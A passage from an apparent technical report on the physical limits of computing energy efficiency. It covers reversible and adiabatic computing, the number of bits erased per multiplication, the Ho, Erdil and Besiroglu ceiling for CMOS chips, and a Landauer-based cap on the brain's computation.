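| 3. Flip the answer if t is 1 | 1 1 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4. Repeat step 2 | 1 1 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
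| 5. Repeat step 1 | 1 1 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The circuit now uses five gates instead of two, and the scratch bits end at 0 whatever the inputs were. The answer and the original inputs remain in memory.

For a program of T steps that needs S bits of memory, the 1973 method takes about 2T steps, plus the time to copy the answer. It also needs more memory, about S + T bits if the machine saves one bit per step. A program that runs for 1e15 steps in one gigabyte would then need about 125 terabytes (own arithmetic).

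Bennett published a more economical version in 1989. It divides the run into stretches and saves a snapshot of the whole memory at the end of each one. *Time, Space, and Energy in Reversible Computing* describes the rule as a game with pebbles on a line: the machine may create or clear a snapshot only while the one before it still exists, because it does either by rerunning the stretch between them. To cross m stretches, the machine goes forward m times and then clears all the snapshots except the last, which takes m − 1 backward runs. It can then treat the whole journey as one long stretch and repeat the trick at a higher level. With stretches of S steps and n levels, where mⁿ = T/S, the totals are (own derivation)

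time ≈ T × (2 − 1/m)ⁿ

memory ≈ S × [n(m − 1) + 1].

The next table applies these formulas to a program a million stretches long. It leaves out the reversible work inside each stretch, which would roughly double the time again.

| Levels (n) | Stretches per level (m) | Memory, relative to S | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 2 |
| 2 | 1,000 | 1,999 | 4 |
| 3 | 100 | 298 | 8 |
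| 6 | 10 | 55 | 47 |
| 20 | 2 | 21 | 3,300 |

Jess Riedel told Open Philanthropy that the 1989 method makes a program at worst two or three times slower, with a modest overhead in memory. That looks too optimistic for long programs, because keeping either the slowdown or the memory use small greatly increases the other. Condon and colleagues list as an open problem whether any method can keep both time and memory within a constant factor of the original program's.

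A machine can also be mostly reversible, and *Reversibility and Adiabatic Computation* analyses how a limited number of erasures can reduce the memory needed. A machine that erased one old snapshot of S bits after every 1,000 × S steps would erase a thousandth of a bit per step (own arithmetic). Computing therefore doesn't have to be fully reversible to erase far less than one bit per operation.

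### Whether reuse cancels the saving

Wolpert told Open Philanthropy that reversible computing does not avoid Landauer's bound if the computer is to be reused. Riedel thinks it does for most interesting computations. Their disagreement depends on four premises.

1. A step that loses no information has no minimum heat.
2. A machine can clear its intermediate results without erasing them.
3. Before the next calculation, it must erase the old input.
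4. That erasure releases as much heat as the reversible steps saved.

Neither disputes the first premise. On the second, Wolpert told Open Philanthropy that reuse means erasing everything the computer stored along the way, but Bennett's backward run avoids that erasure. Wolpert had written in a survey the year before that the method leaves no garbage bits at the end. He estimated that it needs about twice as many gates, twice the running time and up to three times as many connections from each gate.

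Wolpert is right about the third premise, as an argument in his survey shows. Suppose a reversible circuit could turn an input x into an answer f(x) without dissipating heat or leaving any trace of x. A slow, logically irreversible device can make the same conversion. Run backwards, that device would take heat from the surroundings, do work with it, and turn f(x) back into a random input that gives the same answer. Alternating the two would convert heat entirely into work indefinitely, which the second law forbids. The leftover copy of x prevents this, because erasing it must release at least as much heat as the cycle would have taken in.

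The one exception is when the answer determines the input, because the machine can then calculate the input from the answer and use it to clear the leftover copy. Condon and colleagues point out that this takes as long as computing the function in reverse, which can be impractically slow. Most useful programs also give the same answer to many different inputs, so the exception rarely helps.

The conclusion depends on the fourth premise, which is true for some programs and false for others. For example, to compute the AND of a thousand random bits, an ordinary circuit needs 999 gates, while a reversible one leaves a thousand input bits to erase, so reversibility saves almost nothing. Condon and colleagues show that a chain of ordinary AND gates, each tuned to the data it will receive, wastes only a small fixed amount of energy beyond the Landauer minimum, however many inputs there are. Wolpert's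 objection is fully correct for this computation.

One layer of a neural network might multiply 10,000 input numbers by a grid of 100 million stored weights to produce 10,000 outputs. If an ordinary chip erased only one bit per multiplication, it would erase 100 million bits. A reversible chip would have to erase only the inputs and outputs, which at 8 bits each come to 160,000 bits, or 0.16% as many (own arithmetic). The weights stay in place for the next input. Adding a product to a running total is also easy to undo by subtracting the same product, as long as the machine doesn't round the total. The memory overhead should therefore be much smaller than the table suggests for a general program, which makes Riedel's premise the better one for the arithmetic that AI uses most.

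Wolpert warns in his survey that the benefit of a reversible circuit can't be calculated by counting the bits that an ordinary circuit erases, since a better ordinary circuit might erase fewer. For example, Condon and colleagues find that a standard sorting network, given n different numbers in random order, wastes energy in proportion to n log² n, although the information that sorting destroys grows only as n log n. Putting an almost-sorting network in front of it reduces the growth of the total heat to n log n. Better irreversible designs can therefore achieve part of the saving expected from reversible computing. But they can't release less heat than the minimum set by the information that the whole task destroys, and neither can a reversible machine that has to clear its inputs.

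### Charging slowly

A perfectly reversible program still needs energy to advance steadily. Bennett imagined a machine that thermal motion moves one step forward or back at random. It would need no energy, but it would take about N² moves to finish N steps. Supplying a small energy ε per step, well below kT ln 2, keeps it moving forward and uses εN in total. In 2022 Hannah Earley, then a researcher at Cambridge, rigorously analyzed how efficient reversible computers could be. According to Quanta Magazine (2025), she found that they emit much less heat than ordinary computers but always emit some.

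A chip stores a bit as electric charge on the capacitance C of its wires and transistors. An ordinary chip charges that capacitance by connecting it abruptly to a supply at voltage V. Half of the energy drawn, ½CV², turns into heat during charging, and the other half turns into heat when the chip later drains the charge to ground. Lowering the resistance R of the path doesn't reduce this heat, because the current rises to match.

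*Adiabatic switching* raises the supply voltage gradually, over a time t much longer than RC, so there is never much voltage across the resistance. The current is then CV/t, and the heat follows from Ohm's law (own derivation):

heat = current² × R × t = (RC/t) × CV².

Doubling the ramp time halves the loss. Lowering the supply just as gradually draws the charge back out for reuse.

Logical reversibility starts to matter here long before chips get near Landauer's bound. To drain a capacitor gradually, the circuit must first connect it to a supply line at the same voltage, and which line that is depends on whether the bit is 0 or 1. Another part of the circuit must therefore still hold the bit's value, or the circuit can only reset the bit by discharging the capacitor abruptly. *RENESIS* (2026), which presents a design tool for such circuits, explains that the energy cannot be recovered unless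 the circuit un-computes the bit.

In an adiabatic chip, reversible logic makes it possible to recover the thousands of kT that ordinary chips lose per operation. Riedel argued that reversible logic isn't worth the trouble while chips lose that much, because the other losses are far larger than the part that Landauer's bound requires. That is correct for a reversible program running on an ordinary chip.

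A circuit with a capacitance of 1e-16 farads, a 0.7-volt supply and an RC time constant of one picosecond (assumed but plausible values) wastes 2.5e-17 joules when charged abruptly, about 8,500 times Landauer's bound for one bit. Ramping the voltage over 17 nanoseconds would reduce the loss to the bound, but that is about 85 clock cycles of a 5-gigahertz processor (own arithmetic).

Leakage makes this worse. A transistor that is switched off still lets through a little current, so a slower chip wastes more energy while it waits. Adding leakage to the formula gives

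heat = (RC/t) × CV² + (leakage current × V × t).

The total loss is lowest at one ramp speed, and a slower ramp produces more heat. With a leakage of one nanoampere, the best ramp takes 0.26 nanoseconds and the loss is still 130 times Landauer's bound. To reach the bound, leakage would have to fall to about 0.06 picoamperes, a reduction of more than ten thousand times.

The power supply is a further difficulty, because its voltage has to ramp up and down in step across the whole chip, and it has to recover energy from the logic. Ordinary chips distribute their clock signal through amplifiers, which waste energy. Without amplifiers, the ramps lose their shape over long wires.

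Running chips slowly to save energy also raises hardware costs. Energy per operation falls in proportion to speed, so cutting it tenfold takes ten times as many chips for the same output. Suppose a chip costs $30,000 and draws 700 watts for four years. At ten cents per kilowatt-hour, its electricity costs about $2,450. Replacing it with ten slow chips would save about $2,200 of electricity and add $270,000 of hardware (own arithmetic). The trade makes sense only if chips become much cheaper, or if the buyer can't get more power at any reasonable price.

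### The case for it, and what the chips have shown

Michael Frank, who built reversible test circuits at MIT in the 1990s and later led a research group at Sandia National Laboratories, is the best-known advocate of reversible computing. In a 2021 talk, *Reversible Computing*, he argued that ordinary computing is approaching hard thermodynamic limits. A signal's energy has to be well above kT or thermal noise will corrupt it, and an ordinary chip loses that energy as heat each time it switches. Frank concluded that reversible computing is the only future for general digital computing. Slides from Sandia describe the remaining challenges as difficult but not insurmountable.

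Frank is now senior scientist at Vaire Computing, a London company founded in 2021, and Earley is its chief technology officer. Their test chip, Ice River, is the best evidence so far that reversible computing works in silicon. According to Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy*, it used about 30% less energy than a regular chip doing the same computation in an August 2025 test. Frank says it is the first chip to combine reversible logic with an onboard energy-recovering power supply.

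Quantum Zeitgeist's *Vaire A British Startup Validates Reversible Computing*, which rewrites a report in the trade publication EE Times, gives more detailed figures from the company. At 500 megahertz, a simple bank of capacitors used 1.77 times less energy than it would have with an ordinary power supply. An adder used 1.41 times less, a saving of 29% (own arithmetic), which fits the Science News figure. The Quantum Zeitgeist article dates the announcement to March 2025, which conflicts with a first test in August.

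Both results fell short of the company's expectations. Before the chip arrived, Vaire's simulations had predicted a 50% saving (Clarke, *Vaire tips ‘reversible computing’ circuit that recycles 50% of energy*). Earley told Clarke that the logic was deliberately simple and unoptimised because the team had put most of its effort into the power supply. In May 2025, Fortune reported that the company's claim that it could halve the electricity for many computations had not yet been independently verified (Kahn, 2025).

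Vaire's 29% saving on an adder is a proof of concept, but a small one. The chip uses a 22-nanometre manufacturing process, several generations behind those used for leading AI chips, and the comparison is with the same kind of circuit on an ordinary power supply. The result doesn't show that a reversible chip can beat the best conventional one. Erik DeBenedictis, whose work on the minimum heat of logic gates is discussed above, told Science News that Vaire was much closer to a useful reversible chip than anyone before it, but had a challenge ahead.

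Vaire's website lists articles up to September 2026, and none reports a newer chip measurement. Other 2026 work predicts larger savings, but only from simulation and analysis. *Evaluating Positive Feedback Adiabatic Logic in 16nm FinFET with a Realistic Power-Clock* (2026) simulated adiabatic gates in a more modern process and found that they used as little as about one-fifth of the energy of ordinary gates, at reduced speeds and raised voltages. *Kinetic Inductors Enable Reversible Logic* (2026) analyses a different kind of circuit and estimates that it loses about one-thirtieth of the energy that enters it.

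A whole computer also saves proportionally less energy than its reversible gates do. In *A software-first paradigm for computing architectures*, Vaire plans to use reversible logic for heavy, repetitive work such as matrix multiplication and ordinary logic for control. If the ordinary parts accounted for a tenth of the original energy, the whole machine could become at most ten times as efficient, even if the reversible parts used no energy (own arithmetic).

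### How long the bound can serve as a cap

Reversible computing does not change the minimum of kT ln 2 per erased random bit, which is as secure as the second law. It could, however, reduce the number of bits erased per operation. A cap on FLOP/J that assumes a fixed number of erasures per operation therefore applies only to machines that erase at least that many bits, and is not a general physical limit.

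The difference is unlikely to matter over the next fifteen years or so. Vaire's road map includes a 4,000-fold gain in energy efficiency, which Fanatical Futurist (2025) describes as probably 10 or 15 years away, or between 2035 and 2040. Forethought's cap for ordinary chips is about three million times the efficiency of 2025 chips. Even if Vaire achieved the whole gain on schedule, starting from the efficiency of 2025 chips, it would still be about 750 times short of that cap (own arithmetic). Given that gap and a measured gain of 1.41 so far, a forecaster can safely use the bound as a ceiling for chips until about 2040.

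After 10 to 15 years, the Landauer cap becomes a guess about engineering. That happens sooner if AI greatly speeds up chip research, because the estimate assumes that people do the work at the usual pace. Forecasts for either case would do better to give some probability to chips that beat the cap, and to limit those chips by leakage and by the price of running large numbers of them slowly. Reversible computing matters less for a cap on the brain's computation, unless neurons turn out to compute reversibly.

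## How many erased bits a calculation takes, and how efficient chips can become

At 300 kelvin, Landauer's bound lets a machine erase at most 3.5e20 bits per joule. A cap on FLOP needs one more number:

maximum FLOP/J = 3.5e20 ÷ bits erased per FLOP

Physics sets the limit of 3.5e20 bit erasures per joule at room temperature, but the number of bits erased per operation depends on the number format, the circuit, and what the machine does with its inputs afterwards. Published counts for a single 8-bit multiplication range from 8 bits to about 3,000, so the same physical limit gives efficiency caps that differ by a factor of nearly 400.

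### Counting the bits in one multiplication

The lowest estimate of erased bits counts only a calculation's inputs and outputs, ignoring the circuit's intermediate steps. An 8-bit multiplication takes two 8-bit numbers and outputs one. If the machine discards the inputs, it goes from 16 bits to 8, so it erases at least 8 bits when the inputs are random. Carlsmith starts from this count in his study for Open Philanthropy. Forethought raises it to 10 to allow for intermediate steps, which is a guess about how few bits an ideal circuit could erase.

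The count of 8 bits per FLOP also fits the operation that AI chips perform most. The chip multiplies an input by a weight, adds the product to a running total, and erases its working copies of the input and the weight. This loses up to 16 bits, and chipmakers count the operation as two FLOP, a multiplication and an addition, so the loss is up to 8 bits per FLOP (own arithmetic).

Rounding causes most of this loss. A chip that kept the full 16-bit product would lose much less, because few pairs of numbers share the same product. *Energy Recovery and Logical Reversibility in Adiabatic CMOS Multiplier* (Hänninen, Lu and colleagues, 2013) puts the theoretical minimum for a full 4-bit multiplication at 5 erasures. This figure seems to reflect the worst case, a product of zero, which 31 of the 256 possible input pairs produce. The average loss over all pairs is 1.9 bits (own arithmetic).

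Real multipliers lose far more information because they are built from small gates that each lose some. A chip multiplies much as children learn to at school, multiplying every digit of one number by every digit of the other and adding up the rows. Two n-bit numbers require n² one-digit products, each from an AND gate, and nearly as many one-digit additions. Hänninen, Lent and Snider (2014) calculated in *Quantifying Irreversible Information Loss in Digital Circuits* that an AND gate with random inputs loses 1.19 bits. A one-digit adder made of five basic gates loses about 5.6 bits, so each pair of digits accounts for a loss of roughly 7 bits (own arithmetic).

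This is close to the figure that Carlsmith takes from a 2011 paper by Hänninen and others, who found that the most efficient current multiplier designs erase 8n² bits, or 512 bits for 8-bit numbers. Hänninen's 2013 paper gives a higher estimate of about 280 bits for a 4-bit multiplier, where 8n² gives 128. It counts about 140 gates erasing up to two bits each, which is a high figure. At 1.19 bits each, the same gates would erase about 170 bits (own arithmetic).

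The highest count comes from Rahul Sarpeshkar, who estimated in 1998 that a digital 8-bit multiplier needs about 3,000 transistors. Carlsmith treats each transistor that switches as roughly one erased bit. The efficiency caps in the table are this report's own calculations from these counts.

| What the count includes | Bits erased per 8-bit multiplication | Maximum FLOP/J at 300 K |
|---|---|---|
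| Discarded inputs only | 8 | 4.4e19 |
| Discarded inputs and a few intermediate steps | 10 | 3.5e19 |
| Every gate in an efficient multiplier (8n²) | 512 | 6.8e17 |
| Every transistor in a standard digital multiplier | 3,000 | 1.2e17 |

Forethought rounds the second row down to 3e19.

Addition shows the same spread. Adding two random 8-bit numbers loses 7.3 bits on average if the machine keeps only the sum. Hänninen, Lent and Snider simulated several adders that work digit by digit. The loss was 8.8 bits with ideal one-digit adders, 38 when those adders were built from XOR, AND and OR gates, and 112 when they were built only from NAND gates, the standard building block of ordinary chips. The arithmetic is the same in every case, so the fifteenfold difference between 7.3 and 112 bits comes from the choice of parts.

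They assumed that each gate works alone and that all its inputs are equally likely. Their figures would be lower if bits were reset jointly or if inputs were predictable, like the many zeros in neural networks.

Jared Kaplan, then a physicist at Johns Hopkins University, offered a simpler rule in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Jared Kaplan, January 23, 2020* (2020). He expected computing systems to erase about one bit per operation. That is right for a logic gate, but an 8-bit multiplication in an ordinary chip takes hundreds of gates. Applying the rule to FLOP gives a cap on efficiency eight times higher than the top row of the table, and no machine that discards its inputs could reach that cap.

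The choice of row depends on what the forecaster wants to rule out. The 8-bit row limits every design that rounds its answers and discards its inputs, whatever circuit it uses. The 512 figure suits a forecaster who expects chips to keep multiplying with ordinary gates, though a better circuit could exceed that limit on efficiency. Sarpeshkar's 3,000 is the weakest basis for a physical limit because it describes how a multiplier was built in the 1990s.

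### What today's chips spend energy on

Even the lowest cap in the table is more than ten thousand times the efficiency of the best chips. Chips will reach other limits first, and finding those limits requires adding up the different ways a chip uses energy. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (2023), by Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, who worked at Epoch AI, does this for CMOS, the type of transistor circuit in nearly every processor.

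Ho and colleagues list typical energy figures for present-day hardware. The arithmetic of a 16-bit FLOP takes about 1.5e-13 joules. Sending one bit across a chip takes about 6e-13 joules, and fetching one bit from main memory takes about 5e-12. Fetching a 16-bit number therefore uses as much energy as about 530 16-bit operations. Nvidia's H100, the leading AI chip when they wrote, uses about 7e-13 joules per 16-bit FLOP at its rated speed and power, so the arithmetic accounts for about a fifth of that (own arithmetic).

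Charging and discharging a wire turns CV² of energy into heat, as with a transistor. Smaller transistors take less energy to switch, but a millimetre of wire has about the same capacitance as it did twenty years ago. Ho and colleagues found a value of about 2 picofarads per centimetre throughout the industry's road maps from 2007 to 2022. Modern chips also contain kilometres of wire. Ho and colleagues cite a 2004 measurement by Magen and others in which wires accounted for about half of the switching energy, and think the share has probably grown since.

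### The model of Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu

Their model adds the energy of the transistors to the energy of the wires for one 4-bit FLOP:

energy per FLOP = (Q × N) + (C × L × N × V²)

Q is the energy of one transistor switch. N is the number of switches and also the number of wires, since each switch is assumed to charge one wire. C is the capacitance per metre of wire, L is the length of each wire, and V is the supply voltage. Ho and colleagues chose 4-bit numbers because they wanted an optimistic ceiling, and researchers had already trained neural networks at that precision.

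| Quantity | Lowest | Highest | Basis for the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy per switch | 3e-20 J | 1e-18 J | Earlier estimates for reliable switches |
| Switches per FLOP | 30 | 3,000 | A 4-bit multiplier, with and without overhead |
| Capacitance per metre | 2e-11 F | 2e-10 F | Up to ten times below today's wires |
| Wire length | 12.5 nm | 190 nm | Five times the spacing of transistors |
| Supply voltage | 0.1 V | 0.6 V | About 0.7 V today |

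**The energy of a switch.** Ho and colleagues start from Landauer's bound and multiply it by 10 to 100 for reliability. Ordinary chips discard the whole signal with each switch, so the heat released equals the height of the energy barrier.

The bottom of their range looks too low. At 3e-20 joules the barrier is about 7 kT, so about one in 1,400 thermal kicks would push the bit over it. A large chip needs about 60 kT, or 2.5e-19 joules, to avoid frequent errors, by the estimate earlier in this report. Starting the range there would cut the midpoint of the transistor-only estimate from 1.9e16 to about 7e15 FLOP/J (own arithmetic).

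**The number of switches.** A 4-bit multiplier needs 16 AND gates, 8 full adders (which add two digits and a carry) and 4 half adders (which add two digits), for a total of 368 transistors. Ho and colleagues round this down to 300, assuming that a designer can merge some parts. Only about a tenth of the transistors in a working chip switch at any step, which gives the lower figure of 30. The same fraction would reduce the 3,000 erasures in Sarpeshkar's multiplier to 300 (own arithmetic).

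The upper figure allows ten times as many transistors, to cover everything else a chip has to do, and assumes that all of them switch. Ho and colleagues got the tenfold overhead from the H100, which has 80 billion transistors and performs about 540,000 16-bit FLOP in each clock cycle, or one for every 148,000 transistors. They guess that at least a third of the chip serves this kind of arithmetic, which is about 49,000 transistors for each FLOP. A bare 16-bit multiplier would need about 4,800, a tenth as many.

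The capacitance of a chip's wires is hard to lower. Thinner wires have more resistance, which slows the signal. Better insulation could help by at most a factor of about four, since silicon dioxide, the usual insulator, has a dielectric constant of about 4 and a vacuum has 1. Spacing the wires further apart makes the chip bigger, so signals have further to travel, and even light travels only 16 centimetres per cycle at the H100's clock speed. The tenfold improvement at the optimistic end is therefore generous.

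They estimated the wire length from the H100's power. If a tenth of its transistors switch in each cycle and each one charges its own wire, the wires must average about 240 nanometres to use 700 watts. That is five times the spacing of transistors in the most advanced chips. The estimate is rough because it attributes all of the chip's power to these wires. They then assumed that the ratio of five will hold as transistors shrink. The industry's road map has the spacing falling only from 48 to 38 nanometres by 2037, which gives the upper length of 190 nanometres. The lower length assumes a spacing of 2.5 nanometres, about five silicon unit cells.

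Voltage matters most because the energy used in the wires is proportional to its square. Lowering it from 0.6 to 0.1 volts cuts that energy by a factor of 36. In theory a transistor can switch at 36 millivolts, but at that voltage it carries only about four times as much current when on as when off, which is too small a difference for a large circuit to work reliably. Lower voltages also make a circuit slower, so it leaks current for longer during each operation. Studies of small circuits cited by Ho and colleagues found that total energy was lowest at about 0.2 volts, and another paper argues that practical chips need 0.5 volts.

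The model has no separate term for leakage. This omission needs justifying because older transistors, which leak about 10 nanoamperes each, would waste 520 watts in a chip with as many transistors as the H100. FinFETs, a newer design in which the channel stands up like a fin, cut this to about a hundredth of a watt. Ho and colleagues conclude that leakage is negligible in most of their cases but comparable with the other losses in the most optimistic ones.

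### From the ranges to a ceiling

The ranges allow anything from about 1e13 to 1e18 FLOP/J, which is too wide to be much use by itself. Ho and colleagues therefore ran a simulation that repeatedly drew a random value for each quantity and calculated the total energy. They drew the values on a logarithmic scale, so that N was as likely to fall between 30 and 300 as between 300 and 3,000. They also let the capacitance, length and voltage rise and fall together to a random degree, because nobody knows how closely the three depend on each other. They admit this step is ad hoc, but think treating the quantities as independent would have made the estimate overconfident.

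The results had a geometric mean of 4.7e15 4-bit FLOP/J and a standard deviation of 0.7 orders of magnitude. Roughly two-thirds of them should therefore lie within a factor of five of the mean, between 9e14 and 2.4e16 4-bit FLOP/J (own arithmetic).

Even in an ideal chip, wires use about as much energy as transistors, so a forecast that counts only transistors misses about half of the energy. The midpoint of the ranges is 1.9e16 FLOP/J for a chip that uses energy only in transistors, and 1.8e16 FLOP/J for one that uses it only in wires (own arithmetic for the wires).

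The published table mistakenly gives the wire-only range as 1.5e13 to 1.3e18 FLOP/J. Those figures fit a formula with V, but the model has V², which gives 2.4e13 to 1.3e19 FLOP/J. The error probably didn't affect the simulation. A rough version of the calculation, with all draws independent, gives about 5e15 with V² and 2.4e15 with V, and the published result is much closer to 5e15 (own arithmetic).

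### Converting to 16-bit numbers

The H100's 1.4e12 FLOP/J is for 16-bit numbers, so Ho and colleagues convert the 4-bit ceiling of 4.7e15 FLOP/J to 16 bits before comparing the two. They assume that energy grows with the square of the number of bits, as the number of one-digit products in a multiplication does. Going from 4 to 16 bits therefore divides the ceiling by 16, to 2.9e14 FLOP/J, which is 207 times the H100's efficiency. They put the chance that progress stops before that point at 50%, and their summary for Epoch AI gives a range of 50 to 1,000 times.

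The square rule is reasonable for a multiplier. *Large-Scale Optical Neural Networks based on Photoelectric Multiplication* (2018) counts the gates in common designs and finds the same sixteenfold drop between 32-bit and 8-bit arithmetic. The rule fits the rest of the chip less well, because moving and storing a 16-bit number takes only four times as many wires and four times as much memory as a 4-bit number. In the usual 16-bit floating-point format, some of the bits hold the sign and the exponent, so the grid multiplies 11-bit numbers and has 121 cells, where the rule assumes 256.

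If energy grew only in proportion to the number of bits, the ceiling for 16-bit numbers would be 1.2e15 FLOP/J, more than 800 times the H100's efficiency (own arithmetic). The true scaling probably lies between the two rules, and the choice of rule changes the headroom by a factor of four.

### What the ceiling leaves out

Ho and colleagues estimated their ceiling for the kind of chip that exists now. They define it as one that works digitally, represents information by electric charge, loses its signal energy with each switch, keeps its memory separate from its logic, and contains no engineered nanomaterials such as carbon nanotube wires. Reversible chips like those Vaire is building fall outside this definition, so progress on them could exceed the ceiling without showing that the estimate was wrong.

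Analog chips are another way past the Ho ceiling. They represent a number by the size of a current or a charge, and Carlsmith cites Sarpeshkar's estimate that an analog 8-bit multiplier needs only 4 to 8 transistors. Noise limits their precision. A flow of N electrons varies at random by about √N, so telling 16 levels apart (4 bits) takes roughly 16², or 256, electrons, and telling 256 levels apart (8 bits) takes about 65,000. At 0.1 volts, the energy would be about 4e-18 joules for a 4-bit multiplication and 1e-15 for an 8-bit one, compared with 2e-16 and 9e-16 joules at the Ho ceiling. An analog chip could therefore use about fifty times less energy than an ideal digital one at 4 bits, but would have no advantage at 8 (own arithmetic). This leaves out the circuits that convert between analog and digital signals, which can easily use more energy than the multiplication.

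The optical design in *Large-Scale Optical Neural Networks based on Photoelectric Multiplication* is also analog. It shines two light signals on a detector whose current depends on their product. The 2018 analysis suggests that such a network could use less energy than the "Landauer limit" of even a low-precision digital chip. This would not violate any law of physics, because that limit is kT ln 2 times the number of gates in a digital multiplier, and the optical design has no such gates.

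In-memory computing, which does arithmetic where the numbers are stored, would mostly bring real chips closer to this ceiling rather than raise it. Ho and colleagues based their estimate on wire lengths within the arithmetic unit and left out data transfers to and from main memory, which in-memory designs avoid. This omission also puts the ceiling higher than ordinary chips can reach, because they have to fetch an AI model's weights to run it.

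The figure of 4.7e15 FLOP per joule is probably also too high for other reasons. At that efficiency, a 4-bit FLOP takes about 2e-16 joules, which is about 580 times Landauer's bound for each of the 128 bits counted by the 8n² formula (own arithmetic). The forecasts Carlsmith reports had chips levelling off at a lower efficiency, between 1,000 and 100,000 times the bound per erased bit.

However, chips tend to exceed the ceilings estimated for earlier technology. In 2005 Michael Frank, an advocate of reversible computing, put the maximum for the technology of the day at about 10 billion 64-bit FLOP per joule. Nvidia's ratings for the H100 work out to nearly 50 billion (own arithmetic). Frank's figure was never meant to apply to FinFETs, and chips may likewise exceed the Ho ceiling if engineers change something its definition holds fixed.

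Ho and colleagues call their paper a first pass and say they could improve its treatment of wire dimensions, the lowest workable voltage and the links between the quantities. It has still become a standard reference, and Forethought takes its figure for how much more efficient the current type of chip can become directly from the paper's estimate.

### How far current chips have come

Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) found that the efficiency of leading AI chips had doubled about every two years. The most efficient chips at 16-bit precision were then Meta's MTIA, at up to 2.1e12 FLOP/J, and the H100. Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, a collection of analyses that runs into late 2026, still gives an improvement of about 40% a year. Another Epoch AI analysis found that the efficiency of graphics chips used for machine learning doubled more slowly,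 every 3 years.

Nvidia's B200, which reached data centres in large numbers in 2025, is a useful check because it handles all three number formats. Nvidia rates it at about 2.25e15 FLOP/s for 16-bit numbers, 4.5e15 for 8-bit and 9e15 for 4-bit, on up to 1,000 watts. The table compares it with the H100 and with the ceilings, all in FLOP/J (own calculations from the ratings and the formulas above).

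| | 16-bit | 8-bit | 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 (2022) | 1.4e12 | 2.8e12 | no 4-bit mode |
| B200 (2025) | 2.3e12 | 4.5e12 | 9e12 |
| Ho ceiling for current types of chip | 2.9e14 | 1.2e15 | 4.7e15 |
| Landauer cap, 8n² bits per FLOP | 1.7e17 | 6.8e17 | 2.7e18 |
| Landauer cap, n bits per FLOP | 2.2e19 | 4.4e19 | 8.7e19 |

At 16 bits, the B200 is 1.6 times as efficient as the H100, an improvement of about 20% a year over the roughly two and a half years between them. With each chip using its shortest number format, the B200 performs 9e12 operations per joule and the H100 2.8e12, an improvement of nearly 60% a year. Much of the recent progress therefore came from less precise arithmetic. This can't continue for long, because 4-bit numbers have few bits left to remove.

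The B200 is 130 times below the Ho ceiling at 16 bits and about 520 times below it at 4 bits. The gap is larger at 4 bits because halving the length of the numbers doubles the speed of real chips but quadruples efficiency under the model's square rule. If chip efficiency improves by 40% a year from 2025, closing these gaps would take about 14 and nearly 19 years, respectively. If it doubles every three years, closing them would take about 21 and 27 years (own arithmetic). A forecast of steady efficiency gains into the 2040s therefore depends on a new kind of chip or on the upper part of the Ho range.

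At 8-bit precision, present chips are about 5.2 orders of magnitude less efficient than the Landauer limit allows if chips keep using ordinary multipliers, and about 7 if they erase only the 8 bits that rounding requires. Forethought's estimate of about 6.5 is lower than 7 mainly because the efficiency it assumes for present chips matches a B200 at 4 bits, not 8.

All of these are peak ratings, and real use falls short of them. According to Epoch AI, GPUs take only about 40% of the power in an AI data centre, and the rest goes to cooling, networking, other processors and so on. A data centre full of B200s would therefore get about 9e11 16-bit FLOP from each joule, even with every chip running at its peak rate (own arithmetic). Chips also spend much of their time waiting for data. In 2026 Epoch AI introduced an index that rates chips by their memory and communication with each other as well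 as by FLOP/s. On that index, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. The difference reflects better use of each FLOP, which a ceiling on FLOP/J doesn't directly limit.

In some forecasts, chips reach Landauer's bound much sooner. *Universal Bound on Energy Cost of Bit Reset in Finite Time* (2021) cites an extrapolation in which the energy of a transistor switch falls to the bound around 2035. Halving every two years from about 1,000 kT in 2014 gives that date (own arithmetic). But an ordinary transistor needs some tens of kT for a reliable bit, so the trend has to flatten before it reaches the bound. Another obstacle is the extra heat from fast erasure, which the 2021 paper studies, because a processor has well under a billionth of a second for each reset.

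## The brain's energy budget as a cap on its computation

A forecaster can cap a chip's efficiency because engineers know what its operations are and roughly how many bits each one erases. Carlsmith's limit method tries to cap the brain's computation in a similar way, although nobody knows what the brain's operations are. The argument has six steps:

1. The brain uses at most about 20 watts.
2. It releases its heat at about 310 kelvin.
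3. By Landauer's bound, it can therefore erase at most about 7e21 bits per second.
4. Each useful operation in the brain erases at least one bit, on average.
5. One FLOP is enough to reproduce what matters about such an operation.
6. A machine with about 7e21 FLOP/s and the right program could therefore match the brain.

Steps 1 to 3 hold up well. Steps 4 and 5 are much harder to defend, and Carlsmith concludes that the best arguments for them have little to do with Landauer's bound.

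### How many bits the brain can erase

Most estimates of the brain's power use fall between 10 and 20 watts, and Carlsmith uses the top figure, 20 watts. Much of that energy is not used for computation. By the rough estimates he cites, upkeep such as making proteins and fats takes 40% of the energy in the whole brain and 25% in the grey matter of the cortex. Spikes, the electrical pulses that neurons send to each other, take another 17% in grey matter, and some of that energy is used only to move information.

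Subtracting both 40% and 17% from 20 watts leaves 8.6 watts, enough to erase about 2.9e21 bits per second. Starting from 10 watts would halve that (own arithmetic). These corrections lower the cap by a factor of two to five, which is small compared with the uncertainty in steps 4 and 5. Jess Riedel told Open Philanthropy that most of the entropy the brain generates has nothing to do with computation, so he expects the brain to compute far less than the cap allows.

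The choice of temperature hardly affects the cap, because the deep brain is less than 1°C warmer than the rest of the body and one degree changes Landauer's bound by about 0.3% (own arithmetic). Riedel said a colder temperature would be relevant only if the brain did something very exotic, such as using electromagnetic waves to send entropy to cold objects outside the body.

Dividing 20 watts by Landauer's bound at body temperature, 2.97e-21 joules, gives 6.7e21 erasures per second, which Carlsmith rounds to 7e21. Anders Sandberg, who studies brain simulation, published a higher figure of 1.6e22 in 2016, using a bound of 1.3e-21 joules, less than half as large.

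Even with the right numbers, this division gives only a rough estimate. David Wolpert told Open Philanthropy that a rigorous version would require a large research project. Landauer's bound applies when entropy falls, but the brain's entropy stays roughly constant. The brain is also an open system that constantly takes in energy and information, and it performs many computations at once.

The cap is correct for a simplified brain that Wolpert described, which performs one computation at a time. Each new input raises the brain's entropy, and each computation lowers it again, releasing heat. The entropy therefore stays level over time even though the brain never stops erasing information.

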